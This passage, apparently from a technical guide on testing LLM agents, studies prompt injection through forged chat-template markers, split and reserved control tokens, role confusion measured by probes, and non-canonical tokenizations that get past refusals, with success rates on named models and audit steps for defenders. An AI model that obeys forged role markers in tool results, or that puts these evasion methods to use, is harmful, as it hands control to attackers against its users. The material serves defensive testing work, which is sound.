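| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
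| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because the table's rates are rounded.)

On three of the four families, most of the attack's success depends on how the tokenizer treats the markers. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, plain-text injection succeeds more often than injection with split markers, so an attacker facing a tokenizer that splits the markers would do better to leave them out.

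The researchers checked whether the gap came from the disturbance at the marker rather than from the missing reserved token. Moving the matched version's extra tokens to the text just before the marker changed the gaps by less than two points. Moving them to the text just after it reduced Llama-3.1's direct-harm gap from 58 to 44 points, still a large effect. Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B also showed nearly the same gaps when the researchers ran them with different software.

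The gap also appears in AgentDojo's longer tasks. Across 409 pairs of user and injected tasks, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. In a separate test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Llama-3.1 carried out the injected goal in 22.5% of cases with reserved markers and 6.7% with split ones.

### Why Qwen3-8B differs

On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers barely helps. The split version still succeeds in 75.3% of direct-harm cases, against 20.4% for plain text, so the model must be responding to the markers' text. Zhan and colleagues tested this by capitalising the first letter of each marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged. This small edit cost the split attack 39 points on Qwen3-8B and less than five points on the other three models in the table. (On Llama-3.1 it slightly helped the attacker.)

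Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, success with the split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with the reserved markers rose slightly. The identity gap therefore grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. In a repeat of the comparison, suppressing the reasoning raised the share of split-marker replies with no tool call from 25% to 64%. The researchers conclude that the model acts on a reserved marker directly, but often needs to reason about the text of a split marker before treating it as the start of a new message. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-32B, where the gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points.

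An operator who switches reasoning off to save time or money should therefore repeat the test with that setting. The gap also depends on the wording of the forged block. With a forged assistant message followed by a user message, Qwen3-8B obeyed in about 94% of cases under every encoding, so the gap disappeared. With a forged system message followed by the start of an assistant reply, the gap was 18.8 points. On Llama-3.1, the same two blocks gave gaps of 55 and 62 points. A small gap with one forged block is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small with another.

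### Replacing the input vector

A reserved token differs from ordinary text in its id and in the input vector that the model looks up for that id. To see how much depends on the vector, Zhan and colleagues kept every token and replaced only the vector at each marker. In the toy example, the sequence would stay 6, 0, 7, but the model would receive a different vector in place of row 7.

They tried three replacements. One was the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary tokens (rows 3, 1 and 2 in the toy). Another was the vector of whichever ordinary token lies closest to the reserved one, and the last was the vector of an unrelated reserved token. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases in InjecAgent and found these success rates:

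| Vector at the marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reserved vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of the marker's ordinary tokens | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Nearest ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| Another reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| For comparison: split encoding | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The particular id hardly matters, since another reserved token's vector works about as well on both models. On Llama-3.1, the vector of a suitable ordinary token works just as well. This weakens a defence that only blocks reserved ids, because an attacker can type ordinary tokens, and adaptive attackers who searched for such tokens recovered most of the lost attack success. However, the swap itself is only a laboratory test, because an outsider cannot write vectors into the model.

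The sensitivity to reserved markers seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that makes an assistant out of a model that only continues text. The researchers compared three models before and after this training. Before it, the models don't end their messages properly, so counting tool calls would not work. Instead, they subtracted the model's score for the user's tool from its score for the attacker's tool, and measured how much higher this margin was with matched markers than with split ones.

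| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

By the sampling formula, raising the margin by 0.68 at temperature 1 roughly doubles the odds that the model picks the attacker's tool over the user's. Before instruction tuning, reserved markers gave the attacker almost no advantage on Qwen3-1.7B and were a disadvantage on the other two models. The researchers' explanation is that during instruction tuning a model sees these markers only where a new message really begins, so it learns to treat a marker's vector as a sign that new instructions follow. This explanation fits all three pairs of base and tuned models, although the size of the change varies greatly between them.

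### Why an earlier experiment found no effect

Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had already tried splitting markers in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, and reached the opposite conclusion. When they split the role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the markers' brackets instead lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, not on special tokens.

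Zhan and colleagues attribute the first result to a measure that was already at its ceiling. Suppose a model has only two options and the attacker's option scores 12 points higher. At temperature 1, its probability is 99.9994%, which rounds to 100.00%. If the lead shrinks by a quarter, to 9 points, the probability is still 99.99%.

To test this explanation, they split the markers into single characters in their own data and measured the probability in a similar way. Like Deng and colleagues, they kept only cases in which the forged template had worked and a plain injection had failed. On Qwen3-8B the probability fell from 99.998% to 99.860%, which closely reproduces the earlier result. On Llama-3.1 it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When they counted completed attacks on Qwen3-8B instead, the same split lowered the attack success rate by 54 points.

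The two measures can differ so widely because they are taken at different points. In their reproduction, Zhan and colleagues wrote the beginning of a tool call into the model's reply, then measured the probability of the attacker's tool among those available. This misses every case in which the model would otherwise have called no tool. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens the tool call, so the reproduction may not match it exactly. The reproduction does show that the probability can be near 100% even when far fewer attacks succeed. Deng and colleagues' finding about brackets is compatible with the later work, because Qwen3-8B is the model on which the text of the markers matters most, but it doesn't support a general claim that reserved tokens are unimportant.

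### Control tokens that the usual setting misses

In Hugging Face tokenizers, the `split_special_tokens` setting stops typed text from becoming control tokens, but only for tokens that the model's configuration file declares special. Many models also have control tokens for tool use, such as the markers around a tool call or its result, and their files often list these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. Even with the setting on, the tokenizer converts typed copies of these tokens without an error or warning.

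Zhan and colleagues measured how common this is among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that met their technical conditions. Many of these models share a tokenizer setup, so there were only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, the setting missed at least one control token for tool use or reasoning that an attacker could insert through text. These configurations had between 1 and 19 such tokens, with a median of 4. Qwen3 models had six and DeepSeek-V3.1 had thirteen, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-oss had none. The count excludes tokens that the template already wrote into the test conversation, so the real number may be higher.

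The researchers then built a forged block from these tokens alone, which ends the current tool result and begins a false second one. They measured its identity gap in percentage points on the four models they tested that have such tokens:

| Model | Gap with role markers | Gap with tool tokens | Drop in attack success when tool tokens replace role markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 11.7 | 25.2 |
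| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 50.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.8 | 9.4 | 45.2 |

A false tool result is a much weaker attack than a false system message, so the usual setting still blocks the more dangerous attack on these models. It does not block false tool results, and agents read web pages and email through tool results.

### Auditing an application

A tester can find out whether untrusted text can become a control token without running the model. If a typed mark becomes a reserved id once, it will do so every time under the same settings. The audit has five steps:

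1. List every control token. Include all the tokens added to the vocabulary, whether or not the configuration declares them special, and every mark that the chat template writes. (Kimi-K2 keeps five of its tool tokens in the basic vocabulary, so a list of added tokens alone could miss them.)
2. For each token, prepare two harmless texts, such as "The library opens at ten on Saturday" with and without the printed form of the token in the middle.
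3. Send both texts through every route by which outside text enters the application: tool results, retrieved documents, email and user messages. Record the ids that reach the model.
4. Count the control ids in each recording. The template produces some of its own, so the two counts should be equal. A higher count for the text with the typed mark means that an outsider can insert that token.
5. Decode the ids and compare the result with the original text. Include leading spaces, accented letters and emoji.

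The last step checks whether the repair damages other text. Zhan and colleagues found that calling the tokenizer's merge routine directly to bypass the search also skips the tokenizer's text preparation. The routine then drops leading spaces, discards some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A test with only control marks would miss this damage, because they consist of plain characters and come out correctly.

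Several programs can show the token ids. OpenVINO's model server has a tokenizing endpoint that returns 14990 and 1879 for "hello world" on Qwen3-8B. Debian's manual for llama.cpp's command-line tokenizer lists one option that prints only ids and another that turns off parsing of control tokens. According to OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025), vLLM's tokenizing endpoint accepts the same chat-template parameter as its chat endpoint, and a caller can use that parameter to overload the server. This is a good reason to keep the endpoint away from the public.

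An inspection tool may use different settings from the service that generates replies, so the tester should record the ids just before they reach the model. For example, an application may encode a web page safely, turn the ids back into text and send the text to a server. The server then tokenizes the whole conversation again and converts the typed mark into a control token. In the toy example, the safe sequence 3, 1, 2 is decoded to "tac", which the server encodes as 7.

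If the audit finds a reserved id, the operator can estimate how much a repair would help by running the same injections with reserved markers and with split markers. Forged markers may still work as text even if the audit finds no reserved ids. With split markers, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 11% of cases on GLM-4.5 and 75% on Qwen3-8B, although no control tokens got through.

Customers of a hosted model cannot carry out this audit, because they send text and never see the token ids. Zhan and colleagues tested only open-weight models on their own servers, so the gaps they report are not direct evidence about commercial services, some of which reject typed control marks. Forged templates can still work on such services. When Chang and colleagues wrapped an injection in GPT-oss's template and gave it to GPT-4o, the success rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1%. OpenAI does not publish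 GPT-4o's template, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those markers reached the model as reserved tokens. A customer who needs to know has to ask the provider how it encodes tool results.

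## Testing whether ordinary text can pass for a role marker

An application can pass the token audit and still obey a forged message in a web page. In that case, the tokenizer has correctly split the copied marker into ordinary tokens, but the model responds to them much as it would to the real marker. Ye and colleagues call this failure role confusion, in which the model treats text as coming from a different role than the one it arrived under. To test for it, a tester keeps reserved tokens out of the untrusted text and measures how much authority the model gives the text because of its wording and layout alone.

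### The real user as the control

Edelman and colleagues ran this test on hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo's workspace family, which covers office work such as email and calendars. In the control runs, the user asked for their own task and, once the model had finished it, for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for their own task, but a tool result contained a forged continuation of the conversation in which the user seemed to ask for the attacker's task.

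They also built a simpler testbed of 24 short tasks in five settings, such as bank accounts and climate control. In each task, the model reads one tool result and then takes one action. The user's task and the attacker's task come from the same pool but call for different actions, so the model's action shows whose request it followed. Without an injection, every model took the right action more than 95% of the time.

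| Model | AgentDojo: request from the user | AgentDojo: request from a tool result | Ratio | Testbed: injection succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | – |
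| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

The user's rate is the right control because an injection can fail for reasons unrelated to roles. Some of AgentDojo's attack tasks are so plainly malicious that a model may refuse them from anyone, and others may be too hard for it. Suppose a model carries out a set of planted instructions 30% of the time. If it also carries them out 30% of the time for its real user, the tool label has given no protection. If it always carries them out for the user, the label has stopped 70% of them. Dividing the injection rate by the user's rate gives 100% in the first case and 30% in the second. Opus 5's ratio of 103.6% doesn't mean that it follows attackers more often than users, since Edelman and colleagues put 100% within the margin of error.

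A tester should still report both rates, because the ratio doesn't show how often the attack works. Sonnet 5 has a much lower ratio than Opus 5, yet it carried out more of the injected tasks (43.2% against 29.7%). The ratio also doesn't show whether the model follows the same instructions from both sources. Suppose a model carries out 50 of 100 instructions when the user gives them, and 50 of the same 100 when they come from a web page. The ratio is 100%, but only 30 instructions may be in both groups. The label would then have stopped 20 instructions that the model accepts from its user.

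These rates are far above the 0.2% that Anthropic reported for a single attempt against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. That benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, whereas Edelman and colleagues wrote a forged conversation specifically to test role spoofing and inserted it unescaped into the tool result. About two thirds of their testbed's injected cases also involve no security-sensitive action, so they contain fewer signs of an attack. A low attack success rate on a general injection benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish a forged user message from a real one.

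### Three rules that agree on ordinary conversations

A two-layer model can follow the rule of looking back to the last reserved token, and Edelman and colleagues worked out suitable settings for one by hand. Their construction also shows why a model may not learn the rule through training.

The first layer records, for each role name, whether a real marker or an imitation stands just before it. The second layer gives every position j in the conversation a score and reads the role at the position with the highest score:

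score(j) = κ·j + β·(nⱼ + rⱼ + η·fⱼ)

Here nⱼ is 1 if the token at position j is the role name "user" or "tool", rⱼ is 1 if a real reserved marker comes just before that token, and fⱼ is 1 if an imitation does. Each is 0 otherwise. The term κ·j gives more weight to recent text, and β is large enough that recency can't outweigh a marker. The setting η determines how much an imitation counts.

Suppose a conversation has up to 100 tokens, with κ = 1 and β = 200. A real marker precedes the name "tool" at position 20, and a forged marker inside the tool's text precedes the name "user" at position 60. The score for "tool" is 20 + 200 × 2 = 420. With η = 0, the score for "user" is 60 + 200 = 260, so the model correctly reads "tool". With η = 1, the score for "user" is 60 + 200 × 2 = 460, so the model reads "user" instead.

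In a conversation without forged markers, fⱼ is 0 everywhere, so η doesn't affect the result. Training on such conversations therefore doesn't push η toward the safe setting. Edelman and colleagues use the construction to illustrate a possible mechanism, and don't claim that trained models contain this exact one.

A model can also ignore the markers altogether and infer the role from content, meaning the style and sense of the text. The three rules give the same answers on ordinary conversations and different answers under attack:

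| Rule for finding the role | Ordinary conversation | User-style request in a tool result, no forged marker | Tool-style text after a forged user marker | User-style request after a forged user marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reserved marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Last marker, real or forged | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

An attack that combines a user-style request with a forged marker defeats both faulty rules, which may be why the forged conversations worked on so many models.

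Training can produce either faulty rule. Edelman and colleagues trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations, and ordinary instruction tuning produced the content rule. Further training to resist misleading content moved the models to the other rule, under which they treat forged markers as real. The section on repairs discusses this problem.

An attacker can forge structure in plain text without copying a chat template. *SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injections that use plain-text role labels or separator lines, such as a line marking the end of an email, separately from those that imitate template tokens. A tester who tries only the target model's own markers misses these simpler forms.

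### Asking the model who said what

To find out which cues a model uses, Edelman and colleagues placed a finished conversation in its context and asked whether the message containing a short snippet, which occurred only once, was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the message's true role. The test leaves out everything else that can affect an attack, such as whether the model can carry out the task or would refuse it.

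They prepared two kinds of misleading conversation:

- **Misleading content.** They took several consecutive messages from real agent conversations, removed the markers between them and put all the text into a single message. They then asked about a passage from the middle that had originally come from another role.
- **Forged structure.** They filled the messages with random web text, so that the content gave no hint of the sender, and surrounded a passage with forged markers and role names. They tried several styles of forged marker on each model and kept the most effective one.

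All the models often gave wrong answers, but for different reasons. Misleading content hardly ever affected Gemini 3.6 Flash, while forged structure did. GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers more often with misleading content than with forged structure. The researchers selected the most effective forged marker for each model but didn't do the same for content, which biases the comparison towards finding structure more effective. The GPT-5.4 result goes against this bias, so it is stronger evidence than the Gemini result that a model is more susceptible to one kind of attack than the other.

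In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B answered every question correctly on clean conversations and every question wrongly on both kinds of injection. The 0% score means that it consistently mistook the imitated role for the real one, since a model that had lost track of the roles would guess and be right about half the time.

Edelman and colleagues warn that the wording of the tester's question affected their figures, so the models' reliance on content and on structure may not trade off as neatly as their charts suggest. They also don't claim that a model relies on the same mixture of cues in every setting.

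An attacker can also interfere with the question. The researchers asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B whether the user had sent a passage that came from an injection. Both models wrongly attributed the passage to the user in all 1,000 conversations, and neither made a mistake on 1,000 clean ones. The researchers then added a sentence to the tool result telling the model always to name a tool as the source. With that sentence added, Gemma misattributed none of the injections and Qwen misattributed 25%. The attacker's instruction had changed the models' answers, so they no longer reliably revealed the confusion.

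### Measuring the perceived role inside the model

A role probe avoids this problem by examining the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers h for every token, called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict a role from h while the model itself stays unchanged. Ye and colleagues used a linear classifier, which has one list of weights w and one constant b for each role r:

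P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

They call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for the tool role "Toolness".

The main difficulty is choosing the training text, because user messages in ordinary conversations carry user markers and also sound like users, so a probe could learn either the markers or the style. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and put each passage under the markers of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the text was the same under all five, the probe could learn only how the markers affect the hidden states. They accepted a probe if it also recognised the roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

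They then took 200 real conversations and changed only the markers. If markers determined the role inside the model, a user's words under tool markers should have almost no Userness and a Toolness near 100%. The probes found the following averages for user-written text at the middle layer:

| Model | Userness under user markers | Userness under tool markers | Toolness under tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
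| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The markers lowered Userness by 3 to 12 points, but the text kept most of its apparent role. Assistant-style text was affected even less, with an 85% to 98% probability for the assistant role under tool markers.

The cue can be as small as a space. On gpt-oss-20b, a common opening word strongly raised the probability for the reasoning role when its token had no leading space, but not when it had one. The model's template starts its reasoning directly after a marker, so during training the version without a space occurs mostly at the start of reasoning.

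Position also affects which role text appears to have. Ye and colleagues removed the role markers from conversations, shuffled the messages and inserted a correctly marked system message at token 100. On gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the beginning had a probability near 100% for the system role, while the real system message had about 5%.

To test whether these measurements are connected with behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b, which had to summarise a web page. The page always contained the same instruction to send out a private file, inside one of 212 frames. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, some copied other models' templates or variants of them, and some gave no role. The probe measured the average Userness of the instruction, excluding the frame.

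When the researchers sorted the attempts by Userness, the success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Frames that named the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. A plain statement that the text came from the user could raise Userness, even though the probe was trained only on real markers.

Frames that name the user might simply be better attacks for some other reason. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that also took the named role into account. For a frame that names the assistant, the fitted relation is

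log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness

where p is the chance of success. It gives 10% at a Userness of 0 and 70% at a Userness of 0.5. Naming the user adds only 0.84 to the right-hand side, as much as a rise of 0.14 in Userness. Userness thus predicts success even among frames that name the same role.

This is still a correlation on one model, because the researchers changed the frames and not the hidden states. A separate experiment comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers put imitations of the model's own reasoning into users' messages, then reworded the imitations in ordinary prose that kept the argument. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewording lowered the average probability for the reasoning role from 79% to 29% and the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%, as role confusion would predict.

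A tester needs access to the model's internal states to train a probe, which rules out hosted models. A linear probe can detect only differences between roles that a weighted sum can separate. Ye and colleagues examined four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Edelman and colleagues later trained probes on whole conversations instead of single messages, which made the probes reliable enough to serve as detectors.

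### Why the results on reserved tokens disagree

Zhan and colleagues measured an identity gap of 39 to 66 points on three of four open-weight families. Edelman and colleagues used only split markers and came close to the real user's success rate on several models. In response to the earlier work, they argue that even modern models remain vulnerable to a correctly implemented attack that uses no real special tokens.

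The two results are compatible, because the identity gap is a difference between two encodings and Edelman and colleagues measured only one of them. Their success rates do limit how large the gap could have been. An attack can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so

identity gap ≤ 100 − success rate with split markers

In the testbed, reserved tokens could not have added anything on GPT-5.4 and the two Opus models, and could have added at most 27.5 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each limit applies only to one attack on one model. With a weaker forged message, reserved tokens might matter a great deal on the same models.

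**Different models.** The two groups attacked entirely different models, and the response to a marker's text varies widely between models. Zhan and colleagues compared three forms of the same injection without any reserved tokens. One had role labels in plain words, one had markers with two letters changed, and one had exact copies of the markers, split into ordinary tokens. The success rates for direct harm were:

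| Model | Plain role labels | Altered markers | Exact markers, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 39.6% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.1% | 26.2% | 10.8% |

Text that more closely resembles the real marker helps the attacker on Qwen3-8B but not on Llama-3.1. The altered markers use four more tokens than the exact ones on Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, which accounts for some of the differences on those models. No single figure can describe how much reserved tokens matter for all three models.

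The disagreement isn't simply between hosted and open-weight models. When Edelman and colleagues prepared test data for their detector, they ran each AgentDojo injection eight times on two open-weight models. At least one run succeeded in 253 of 300 cases on Qwen3.5-27B and in 288 of 300 on Gemma 4 31B. These counts also help because outsiders can't inspect the token ids on a hosted service to confirm the researchers' statement that tool results reach the models with special tokens split.

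**Injected content.** Zhan and colleagues mostly forged a system message with a harmful instruction. Edelman and colleagues forged a longer exchange that contained the assistant's reply to the first tool result, a user message asking for the attacker's task, and a false tool call with its output. On GLM-4.5, changing the forged role from system to user raised the success rate with split markers from 11.4% to 35.8% and reduced the identity gap from 59 to 34 points. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1, the same change moved the gap by less than three points.

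Zhan and colleagues tried one block that is closer to the later study's, consisting of a forged assistant message followed by a user message. It left no identity gap on Qwen3-8B, but on Llama-3.1 its split version reached only 45.4%, compared with 100% with reserved tokens. More convincing content can therefore replace the reserved token on some models, though this block did not on Llama-3.1.

**Unescaped input.** Many tools return data in a format that rewrites certain characters. JSON, for example, writes a line break inside a text as a backslash and the letter n, which spoils the layout of a forged message. Edelman and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with such restrictions on two models:

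| Model and format | From the user | From a tool result | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, YAML | 57.3% | 49.6% | 86.6% (76.7–95.9) |
| GPT-5.4, JSON | 57.5% | 47.5% | 82.6% (74.6–90.4) |
| Claude Opus 5, JSON | 32.7% | 27.3% | 83.6% (75.6–91.8) |

The ratios are lower than with unescaped input but still high. There is no ratio for Opus 5 with YAML, AgentDojo's default format, because the attack did not work there. Unescaped input explains some of the attack's strength, and on Opus 5 the format determined whether the attack worked. Unescaped input can't explain the identity gap, because the two encodings that Zhan and colleagues compared contain the same characters.

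InjecAgent and the testbed of Edelman and colleagues measure success too similarly for the measures to account for a difference of 50 points. Both require one action after one tool result. In 97.5% to 100% of the InjecAgent successes, the model called only the attacker's tool, so the injection had replaced the user's request.

On AgentDojo the choice of measure matters more. Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models carried out under 10% of the injected workspace tasks even with reserved markers, but did not report how often the models carried out the same tasks when a real user requested them. A smaller model may fail because the task is too hard for it, and then its low rate is weak evidence about how it treats roles. A low rate also limits how large the identity gap can be, and for Qwen3-32B the gap on those tasks was only 0.5 points.

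Differences between models are the best-supported explanation, because the gap ranged from almost nothing to about 60 points under a single procedure. The wording of the forged message is the next best supported. A direct test would put the forged conversation from Edelman and colleagues into Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5 in both encodings, with a real user as the control. Neither paper includes this test. Until someone runs it, testers should treat blocking reserved tokens as proven to help on some models, but not as evidence that an untested model is safe.

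### Running the test on an application

The library's operator can test for role confusion with the greeting and a few other harmless instructions that leave a visible trace, such as a request to save a note:

1. Send each instruction as the user, several times, and record how often the model carries it out.
2. Put the same instruction into a tool result in four forms: in the style of the page, in the style of a user, in the style of the page after a forged marker, and in the style of a user after a forged marker. Include plain role labels as well as copied template markers.
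3. Confirm from the token ids that no reserved token got through. Otherwise, the test can't separate role confusion from a tokenizer fault.
4. Use the application's real tool format, with its normal escaping.
5. Report the user's rate, the rate for each form and the ratio. Also report how many of the instructions that the model carries out for the user it carries out from the page.

The scoring software also needs to be checked. Edelman and colleagues found that AgentDojo's default runner is open to injection. For more than 60% of task pairs, they could write attacks that counted as successful before the agent had done anything. They excluded these attacks from their results. Testers can catch this fault by running every case once with an agent that takes no action, since any success recorded in that run must come from the test software.

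## Testing the same text under different token encodings

The tests for forged markers compared a reserved token with ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. Ordinary words can also be encoded in more than one way. A model that refuses a request in its canonical tokenization, the one its tokenizer normally produces, sometimes complies with the same request in a non-canonical one. The risk to an application depends on whether an outsider can choose the encoding, and most applications don't allow that.

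### How many encodings a string has

The toy vocabulary can spell "cat" in four ways:

| Tokenization | Ids | Distance from canonical |
|---|---|---|
| cat (canonical) | 6 | 0 |
| ca + t | 4, 3 | 2 |
| c + at | 2, 5 | 2 |
| c + a + t | 2, 1, 3 | 3 |

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters. Each gap either contains a token boundary or doesn't, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the string. For "cat" the limit is 2² = 4, and all four splits are possible with the toy vocabulary because every piece of "cat" is a token. The limit for "tac" is also four, but the ordinary tokens allow only one split because neither "ta" nor "ac" is in the vocabulary. "cat cat" has a limit of 2⁶ = 64 but only 4 × 4 = 16 tokenizations, since no token joins a letter to a space. A 40-character question has up to about 550 billion tokenizations.

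The limit applies to the number of ways to split the text. There can be more id sequences than splits, because different ids can decode to the same string. For example, Geh and colleagues found that ids 330 and 235317 in Gemma2's vocabulary both decode to "q".

### Sampling encodings at a chosen distance

Nobody can test 550 billion encodings, so a tester has to draw a sample. Geh and colleagues sort encodings by their distance from the canonical one, which is the number of token insertions needed to turn the canonical encoding into the other. Deletions don't count. Turning "cat" into "c" + "at" takes one deletion and two insertions, so the distance is 2. An appendix to their paper gives a different formula that counts boundaries, and with it the three non-canonical encodings of "cat" have distances of 1, 1 and 2. A tester who reports a distance should therefore state how they counted it.

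The 16 encodings of "cat cat" are spread unevenly over the distances:

| Distance | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of encodings | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Most encodings of a longer string differ from the canonical one by a distance of about half the number of characters. A sample from all encodings would almost never include one close to the canonical encoding, so the tester needs to choose a distance first and then sample encodings at that distance.

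A decision diagram represents all the possible tokenizations of a string. For "cat", it has four points, numbered 0 to 3, for the start of the string, the two gaps between letters and the end. Each token is an arrow from the point where it begins to the point where it ends, so "c" leads from 0 to 1, "ca" from 0 to 2 and "cat" from 0 to 3. Every route from 0 to 3 is one tokenization.

Choosing each arrow with equal probability would bias the sample. Three arrows leave point 0, so "cat" would come up a third of the time, but "c" + "at" only a sixth of the time. The sampler corrects this by weighting each arrow by the number of routes that continue from its end. Two routes continue after "c" and one each after "ca" and "cat", so the sampler chooses "c" half the time, and each of the four tokenizations comes up a quarter of the time.

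To fix the distance, the sampler also keeps a budget b of insertions. Let N(i, b) be the number of ways to complete the string from point i while spending exactly b. Then

N(i, b) = Σ N(j, b − cost)

where the sum covers every token that leads from i to a later point j. The cost is 0 if the canonical tokenization has the same token in the same place, and 1 otherwise. At the end of the string, N is 1 if nothing remains of the budget and 0 if something does. N is also 0 wherever the budget has fallen below zero.

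For "cat" with a budget of 2, the arrow "cat" reaches the end without using any of the budget, so it contributes 0. The arrow "ca" leaves a budget of 1, which "t" uses up, so it contributes 1. After "c", the token "at" uses exactly the remaining budget, while "a" + "t" would exceed it, so "c" also contributes 1. The total is 2, which matches the table, and the sampler picks "ca" or "c" with equal probability. The diagram stays manageable for longer text. Geh and colleagues needed fewer than 1,600 arrows for 20-character strings with the Llama3 tokenizer.

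Simpler samplers miss some encodings. One common method splits canonical tokens into smaller ones, so it can never produce a token that crosses a canonical boundary. For example, it cannot turn Llama3's "p" + "enguin" into "peng" + "uin". *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different limit in a method that repeatedly splits tokens in two. That method cannot turn "revolution" into "re" + "vol" + "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is a token, because it needs one of them as an intermediate step. It also favours some of the encodings it can reach over others. Anyone who claims to have tested "random tokenizations" therefore needs to describe the sampler.

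### Whether the meaning survives

Testing refusals under unusual encodings is of little use if the model can no longer understand the request. Geh and colleagues checked this with 15 multiple-choice questions, ranging from the capital of France to the region that gave element 117 its name. They tested Llama3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma2 (2 billion) and OLMo2 (7 billion). At each distance from the canonical encoding, they drew 128 encodings and recorded how often the correct answer had the highest probability. Accuracy declined gradually with distance, so encodings near the canonical one kept most of the meaning.

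Fifteen questions are very few, but Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found the same pattern on 20 benchmarks. They compared canonical input with a random tokenization, drawn evenly from all those finer than the canonical one, and with input spelled out character by character. The table gives the share of its canonical performance that each model kept on average:

| Model | Random tokenization | Character by character |
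|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Random tokenization lowered OLMo-2-7B's score by 37 points on a set of hard science questions but by only 2 points on a test of open-ended instructions. A non-canonical encoding can also improve performance. On sums with ten-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.5% with its usual tokenization, which groups digits in threes from the left, and 70.2% with the digits grouped from the right.

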